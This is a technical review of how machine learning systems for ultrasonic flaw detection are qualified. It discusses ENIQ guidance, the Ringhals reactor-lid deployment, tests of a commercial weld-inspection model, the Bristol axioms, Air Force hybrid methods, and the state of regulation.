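Even a system that finds 99% of such flaws will fail the 29-flaw test about a quarter of the time, because it will miss at least one. A program that labels everything "flaw" will always pass, so a trial also needs plenty of sound metal and a limit on false calls.

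### What the trial leaves out

A probability of detection (POD) of 90% is an average over flaws of one size under the conditions of the trial. The system might find each crack in 90% of scans, or it might find 90% of the cracks in every scan and always miss the rest. Repeating the scan helps only in the first case. A frozen model may well miss a crack with an unusual echo every time.

The probability of detection (POD) measured in a trial also does not carry over to other conditions. Every scan in a well-run trial has good contact and the right settings, so the trial measures how often the system finds flaws in valid data. The POD for a scan without contact is close to zero, regardless of the certified figure.

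Sizing trials have a similar limitation. The usual measure is the root mean square error. If a model sizes 19 cracks to within 0.5 mm and gets the twentieth wrong by 5 mm, the root mean square error is at most 1.2 mm, which looks acceptable. A qualification body can catch the bad result by also limiting the largest error allowed in the trial, but that limit doesn't bound the error on the next crack.

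### The European guidance

ENIQ published its guidance on machine learning, Recommended Practice 13, in 2021. It wrote the document for reactors in service but considers the principles suitable for manufacturing and other industries. How much qualification a system needs depends on what the model does and how much of the data a person still reads.

| Use of the model | What the analyst reads | What ENIQ expects the owner to qualify |
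|---|---|---|
| Separate check after a human analysis | Everything | The model, because its results may influence the analyst |
| Alerts during a human analysis | Everything | The model |
| Screening | Flagged areas | Detection and position, plus characterisation and sizing if the model does them |
| Autonomous analysis | Nothing | Detection, position, characterisation and sizing |

The entry for the separate check is debatable. EPRI took the different position in a 2022 brief that a model needs qualification if the plant takes credit for its result in a required examination, but not if it only provides oversight. ENIQ considers the same argument but rejects it because people may not stay independent of a result they can see. Bertović's experiment, in which every trainee accepted at least one of the aid's errors, supports ENIQ here.

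An owner makes its case first with a technical justification, which is a written argument, with evidence, that the system can do the job, and then with practical trials. For a conventional inspection, the written argument relies on physics. Engineers work out which flaws will be hardest to detect, test the inspection on those, and argue that the others must be easier. ENIQ expects more experimental evidence for a machine learning system, because nobody can derive its decision rules from physics. ENIQ also counts flaw types that were rare in the training data as worst cases, even if their echoes are strong.

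Conventional qualification has an open trial, which tests the procedure on samples the team may study, and a blind trial, which tests the operator. For a model, ENIQ recommends merging them into one blind trial, since the operator matters less. The developers must know nothing about the trial data beforehand. To measure how much margin the system has, the trial can include flaws below the required detection size. The system may miss these without failing.

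In ENIQ's example of a pass mark, the system must find every flaw at or above the required size. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of flaws in the test. Finding all of ten shows only that the probability of detection (POD) is at least 74%, at 95% confidence, so the written justification has to provide the rest of the evidence.

The software must be frozen, but development can continue. ENIQ describes training a second copy of the model on new inspections while the qualified copy remains in use. Nobody may use the second copy's results until it has passed its own qualification.

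ENIQ exempts a system from new trials if it has already been used in similar settings and the data have not changed. ENIQ does not prescribe a test for whether the data have changed, so much depends on the qualification body's judgement.

ENIQ addresses uncertainty at the level of the model. It recommends estimating how much the results would vary if the developers had trained on different data, either with a probabilistic model or by comparing several models. An owner could do this once, report it in the justification and then install a model that returns labels without uncertainty estimates. The guidance does not require the software to attach an error bound to each result or to reject a bad scan. Its closest equivalent to an input check is the advice to monitor the false call rate, which fell in most of the failures described earlier.

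The 2021 text still appears to be current. In November 2025, ENIQ's list of reports showed only the first issue. ENIQ's *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026), the fifth issue of the parent document, adds Recommended Practice 13 to its table of supporting documents.

### Ringhals

The first qualified use of machine learning in a nuclear ultrasonic inspection began at Ringhals on 3 June 2025, according to the American Society for Nondestructive Testing's news item *AI Takes on Key Role in Qualified Ultrasonic Testing at Swedish Nuclear Plant*. EPRI and the Finnish company Trueflaw developed the system, Wesdyne carried out the inspection, and the Swedish Qualification Centre issued the qualification.

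The model screens ultrasonic data from the openings in the reactor lid. EPRI Journal reports that the developers trained it on field data from cancelled or decommissioned components and added artificial flaws to increase variety. The flag rate of about 3% comes from earlier field trials, which ran separately from the formal inspections. The developers had set the model to favour detection over a low flag rate.

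Vattenfall, which owns the plant, wanted the model to screen all the data before any analyst saw them. Leif Esp, the EPRI manager who worked with the company, called this "kind of an aggressive first step". Ringhals had no suitable mockups, so EPRI shipped some from the United States, and the Swedish body approved them.

The Swedish qualification kept the open and blind stages separate. In the blind stage, the model had to find every flaw before the analysts could begin their own test. It did, and the analysts then all passed with access to the model's flags and the full data set.

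Because the model had already flagged every flaw, no analyst faced one that it had missed. The test therefore measured whether analysts recognise flagged flaws, which is their task in service, but gave no evidence that they would catch the model's mistakes. Neither account gives the number of flaws in the mockups, so the confidence level for the 100% result can't be calculated.

In the first outage, the analysts distrusted the model and reviewed all the data themselves. Within several days they were confident that it was not missing anything. In the second outage, Vattenfall relied on the model from the start, and Esp reports a shorter examination. EPRI's *Applying Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning to Reduce Primary Component NDE Inspection Time* describes one review that fell from four days to about four hours, which gives an idea of how much time could be saved.

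The full recheck was a sensible precaution, and it used real data from the plant, which mockups can't replace. It would have exposed a gross mismatch, such as a model that flagged half of every scan. It was a much weaker test for missed flaws, because real flaws are rare, and if a lid contains none, a model that flags nothing matches the analysts' results perfectly. A few days of agreement are therefore good evidence that the model suits the plant's ordinary signals, but they don't establish much about its POD there.

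### A commercial model on harder welds

Trueflaw also makes Box, the commercial system that Elen and colleagues tested at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory on welds between different metals. The earlier figures, a 92.5% detection rate with three misses, imply 37 detections among 40 flaws. That is well short of demonstrating 90% detection at 95% confidence, which would take 76 flaws with three misses.

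The false calls are harder to interpret. Elen and colleagues report a false call probability of 44% and a precision of 0.44. That precision means that 44% of the graded calls were real flaws and 56% were false, or nearly 50 false calls for 37 real flaws. The false call probability must therefore measure something else, perhaps the share of sound regions where the system made a call.

Grading required much human judgement. Box often marked one flaw several times, such as once for the crack's tip and again for an echo that had changed wave type. In one sample output with six calls, a senior inspector accepted two as detections and discarded the other four, three as duplicates of the same crack and one because it had no size. The precision excludes such duplicates, but an analyst in the field would still have to read them.

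Unfamiliar settings probably don't explain the errors. The team recorded its scans with the same procedure that produced Box's training data, and it left out cast stainless steel because no suitable procedure existed. The test was within the intended domain, so even a perfect detector of data from outside that domain would have accepted most of these scans.

Elen reports that the newer version detected all 40 flaws. This result supports a POD of at least about 93% at 95% confidence, provided that the flaws can be treated as independent and that nobody had tuned the new version on the same mockups. Within a few months, an update had raised both the detection rate and the number of false calls, which shows why a qualification applies to only one version of the software.

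The results from Ringhals look much better, but the two tests are not directly comparable. Lid openings are much alike, while welds between different metals scatter sound and vary in shape. The 3% at Ringhals is also a share of all the data, whereas the figures for Box count separate calls.

### The Bristol axioms

Cantero-Chinchilla, Wilcox and Croxford, at the University of Bristol, approached the problem from the model's side. After consulting companies in aerospace, nuclear and renewable energy, and oil and gas, Cantero-Chinchilla and colleagues proposed six principles, which they call axioms:

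1. Developers train the model for a predefined domain of operation.
2. They measure its performance across that whole domain.
3. They quantify the uncertainty from the model, the data and the assumptions.
4. They specify every adjustable parameter, including those used in pre-processing.
5. An autonomous system recognises when an input lies outside its domain.
6. Its results can be traced back through each step to the original data.

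Specifying the pre-processing would have helped in the test where Sun and colleagues skipped the cropping step, because software could have compared the recorded processing steps with the required ones. Specifying it is also the easiest of the six requirements to meet.

Only inspection systems at automation Levels 3 and 4 are required to detect inputs outside their domain. At Level 0 people do everything, and at Level 1 software assists them. At Level 2 the software makes some of the decisions. At Level 3 it carries out a whole inspection that a person has designed and supervises, and at Level 4 nobody needs to be involved.

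That boundary seems too high. The Ringhals tool fits Level 2 best, since analysts judge everything it flags. But in the field trials it left about 97% of the data unflagged, and it handles that data much like an autonomous system would. Nobody would see a bad scan that produced no flags. It would make more sense to apply the requirement to any data that a person will not read, whatever the system's overall level.

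Cantero-Chinchilla and colleagues suggest using the model's epistemic uncertainty to recognise unfamiliar inputs. Pyle's later results cast doubt on relying on this alone, because even the best ensemble's spread was within the normal range for 40% of unfamiliar inputs.

Few published models met the full list when the paper appeared. Most studies covered the domain, the performance and sometimes the uncertainty, but hardly any covered the other three. A 2018 study of weld defects did not even give the range of crack lengths and angles behind its model's reported accuracy, so a user could not tell which cracks the figure applied to. The axioms have no legal force, although the paper describes them as consistent with ENIQ's methodology and with reports from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency.

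### Combining learning with physical models

Lindgren, at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, argues against relying on machine learning alone, partly because of an experiment in which researchers trained small networks on between 50 and 14,000 synthetic examples with varying amounts of noise. More data and less noise reduced the error. But with small training sets, some networks did far worse than average even when the data contained no noise. Lindgren compares those outliers to a large missed flaw, since the largest flaw an inspection can miss matters more for an aircraft than the smallest it can find.

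The other reason is that real structures vary. In an ordinary joint between two fastened metal sheets, up to 22 factors can affect the signal, including tilted holes, shims and the stress from assembly. If each of the 22 had only two possible values, there would be 2²² combinations, or about 4.2 million, which is too many to make a sample for each. Cracks of the same size can also produce eddy current signals that differ by more than 20% of the screen height.

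The laboratory therefore combines at least two of the following: rules that copy an inspector's steps, physical models that calculate what signal a given flaw should produce, and learning from data. For composite panels, the software compares the front-wall echo, the back-wall echo and the signal between them, as an inspector would, and highlights areas that may exceed the rejection limits.

The most complete case is the inspection of a wing beam on the C-130 transport aircraft. Engineers modelled the paths that sound takes through the beam and wrote algorithms to separate crack echoes from echoes off other features. They refined the decision rules on more than 2,000 inspection opportunities from salvaged and artificial parts, then ran a full probability of detection (POD) study before the Air Force deployed the system in 2004. Field teams checked that the data were good enough for the software,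 and an engineer reviewed every suspected crack.

In this inspection, people checked the input data. Lindgren counts ensuring data quality among the inspector's permanent duties. The crack reports did not include an error bound for each crack. The laboratory has since estimated the depth of cracks in bolt holes with an average error of 8.5%, for holes that varied little. It lists statistical bounds on such estimates as a next step.

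Engineers can use a physical model to calculate what should happen in a case nobody has tested, but the model can be wrong. Pyle's networks undersized the 5 mm cracks because of a simplification in the simulation, and a hybrid system built on the same simulation could make the same error. Lindgren therefore insists that simulations used for training be validated and include all the variation expected in service.

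### Rules in the United States and elsewhere

ASME's code has no finished rules for machine learning yet, as far as the public record shows. In January 2025, *NDE-related Action Items* (Orihuela and Swain, 2025) listed two changes in progress, neither with a ballot date. One would extend an Appendix VIII article on computer algorithms to cover the use and qualification of machine learning. The other would define "assisted" and "autonomous" data analysis. ASME's *BPVC November 2025 Schedule* (2025) also lists a Working Group on Assisted Analysis under Section V, which covers examination methods.

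Even a finished revision would take time to reach US power plants, because they follow the edition that the NRC has adopted. In February 2026, the NRC (2026) proposed adopting the 2023 edition, which predates the work on machine learning. Meanwhile, a model can still be put through the existing performance tests. Elen considers machine learning systems nearly able to pass them for reactor lid openings.

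The NRC is still forming its position. In *Artificial Intelligence Preparedness*, Bales and Hall (2025) told state officials in June 2025 that uses of AI in regulated areas were "coming soon", and listed inspection among the uses the agency was preparing for. An NRC working group has discussed nine forms that guidance on AI might take and favoured five, ranging from an internal desk guide to a formal regulatory guide. The programme of the NRC's January 2026 meeting with industry lists a talk on developing an AI qualification protocol, which EPRI had been preparing. According to the NRC's agenda, its staff also presented their perspective on implementing machine learning in inspection at that meeting. These talks are signs of active work, but they don't give plant owners a standard for qualifying a system.

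Outside the nuclear industry, the available documents are mostly advisory or unfinished. Lloyd's Register's *Guidance Note for the Use of Machine Learning and AI in NDE* recommends practices for validation, traceability and oversight, and leaves responsibility with qualified personnel. Materials Evaluation (2024) announced a new standard from the American Society for Nondestructive Testing, with requirements for data collection and criteria for choosing a model. ASTM International's E2862, which ENIQ cites, sets out how to analyse the results of a hit/miss POD trial but does not govern the model's inputs. In 2024, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission issued TR 5469, a technical report on AI in functional safety, the engineering of systems that must fail safely. As a technical report, it describes methods but imposes no requirements.

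Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy report available on the UK nuclear regulator's website, treats unexpected behaviour and dependence on data as challenges for assurance.

The table compares the main documents on the two gaps that concern inspection models.

| Document | Status | Automatic check of each input? | Uncertainty for each result? |
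|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended Practice 13, ENIQ | Guidance for nuclear qualification | No | No, only for the model as a whole |
| Axioms, Cantero-Chinchilla and colleagues | Academic proposal | Yes, at Levels 3 and 4 | Yes, though the method is left open |
| Air Force approach, Lindgren | Practice in one laboratory | No, people check data quality | Not yet, but planned for crack depth |
| Section XI revision, Orihuela and Swain | In progress in January 2025 | Not settled | Not settled |
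| Guidance note, Lloyd's Register | Advisory | Not mandatory | Not mandatory |

### Is a controlled procedure with human review enough?

Supporters of the current approach have a reasonable case. A qualified procedure already fixes the probe, angle and settings, inspectors check their equipment on reference blocks, and an analyst makes the final decision. Human inspectors don't attach an error bound to each judgement either, and the industry has qualified them by trial for decades. ENIQ adds that even experienced inspectors vary in performance, while a frozen model performs in service as it did in the trial.

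That last point holds only while the data resemble those in the trial. For example, a model might find 95% of flaws in good data from a lid with 60 openings. If the probe loses contact in one opening and nobody notices, the POD in that opening falls to zero, but the average for the lid falls only from 95% to 93.4%, which no owner would detect from the results.

The argument from human review is convincing when a model only adds alerts to a full analysis, because an analyst who reads everything will probably notice the missing echoes. It is much less convincing when the model chooses which few per cent of the scan the analyst sees. The analysts at Ringhals could open the rest of the data, but they save time by leaving it unopened.

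The procedure can close this gap without any new kind of AI by requiring the automatic checks on contact, gain and position described earlier, along with regular runs on a flawed specimen. Qualification bodies could also test those checks by including scans with lost contact or a wrong angle in the blind trial and counting how many the system rejects. Requiring a learned detector of foreign data is harder to justify at present because developers can't measure its overall miss rate.

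An error bound for each result matters more for sizing than for screening, because a reported crack size goes into a fracture calculation. A screening model only has to decide what an analyst should look at, and a low threshold sends most doubtful cases to the analyst. EPRI's models for the core shroud, a steel cylinder around the reactor core, are meant to find flaws and measure their length. *AI/ML for Core Shroud and Core Barrel UT Analysis* (Seuaciuc-Osorio, January 2025) rated detection "good" and sizing "promising", with the note that sizing "needs quantifying".

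For sizing, an owner can use either a fixed allowance or a separate interval for each crack. If the qualification trial permits undersizing by up to 2 mm, engineers can add 2 mm to every reported depth and treat a reported 4 mm crack as 6 mm. This will lead to some unnecessary repairs. Intervals from an ensemble could avoid some of them, but the spread was too small on Pyle's 5 mm cracks. Until someone has tested such intervals on enough real cracks, the fixed allowance is the safer choice, and it needs no uncertainty estimate from the model.
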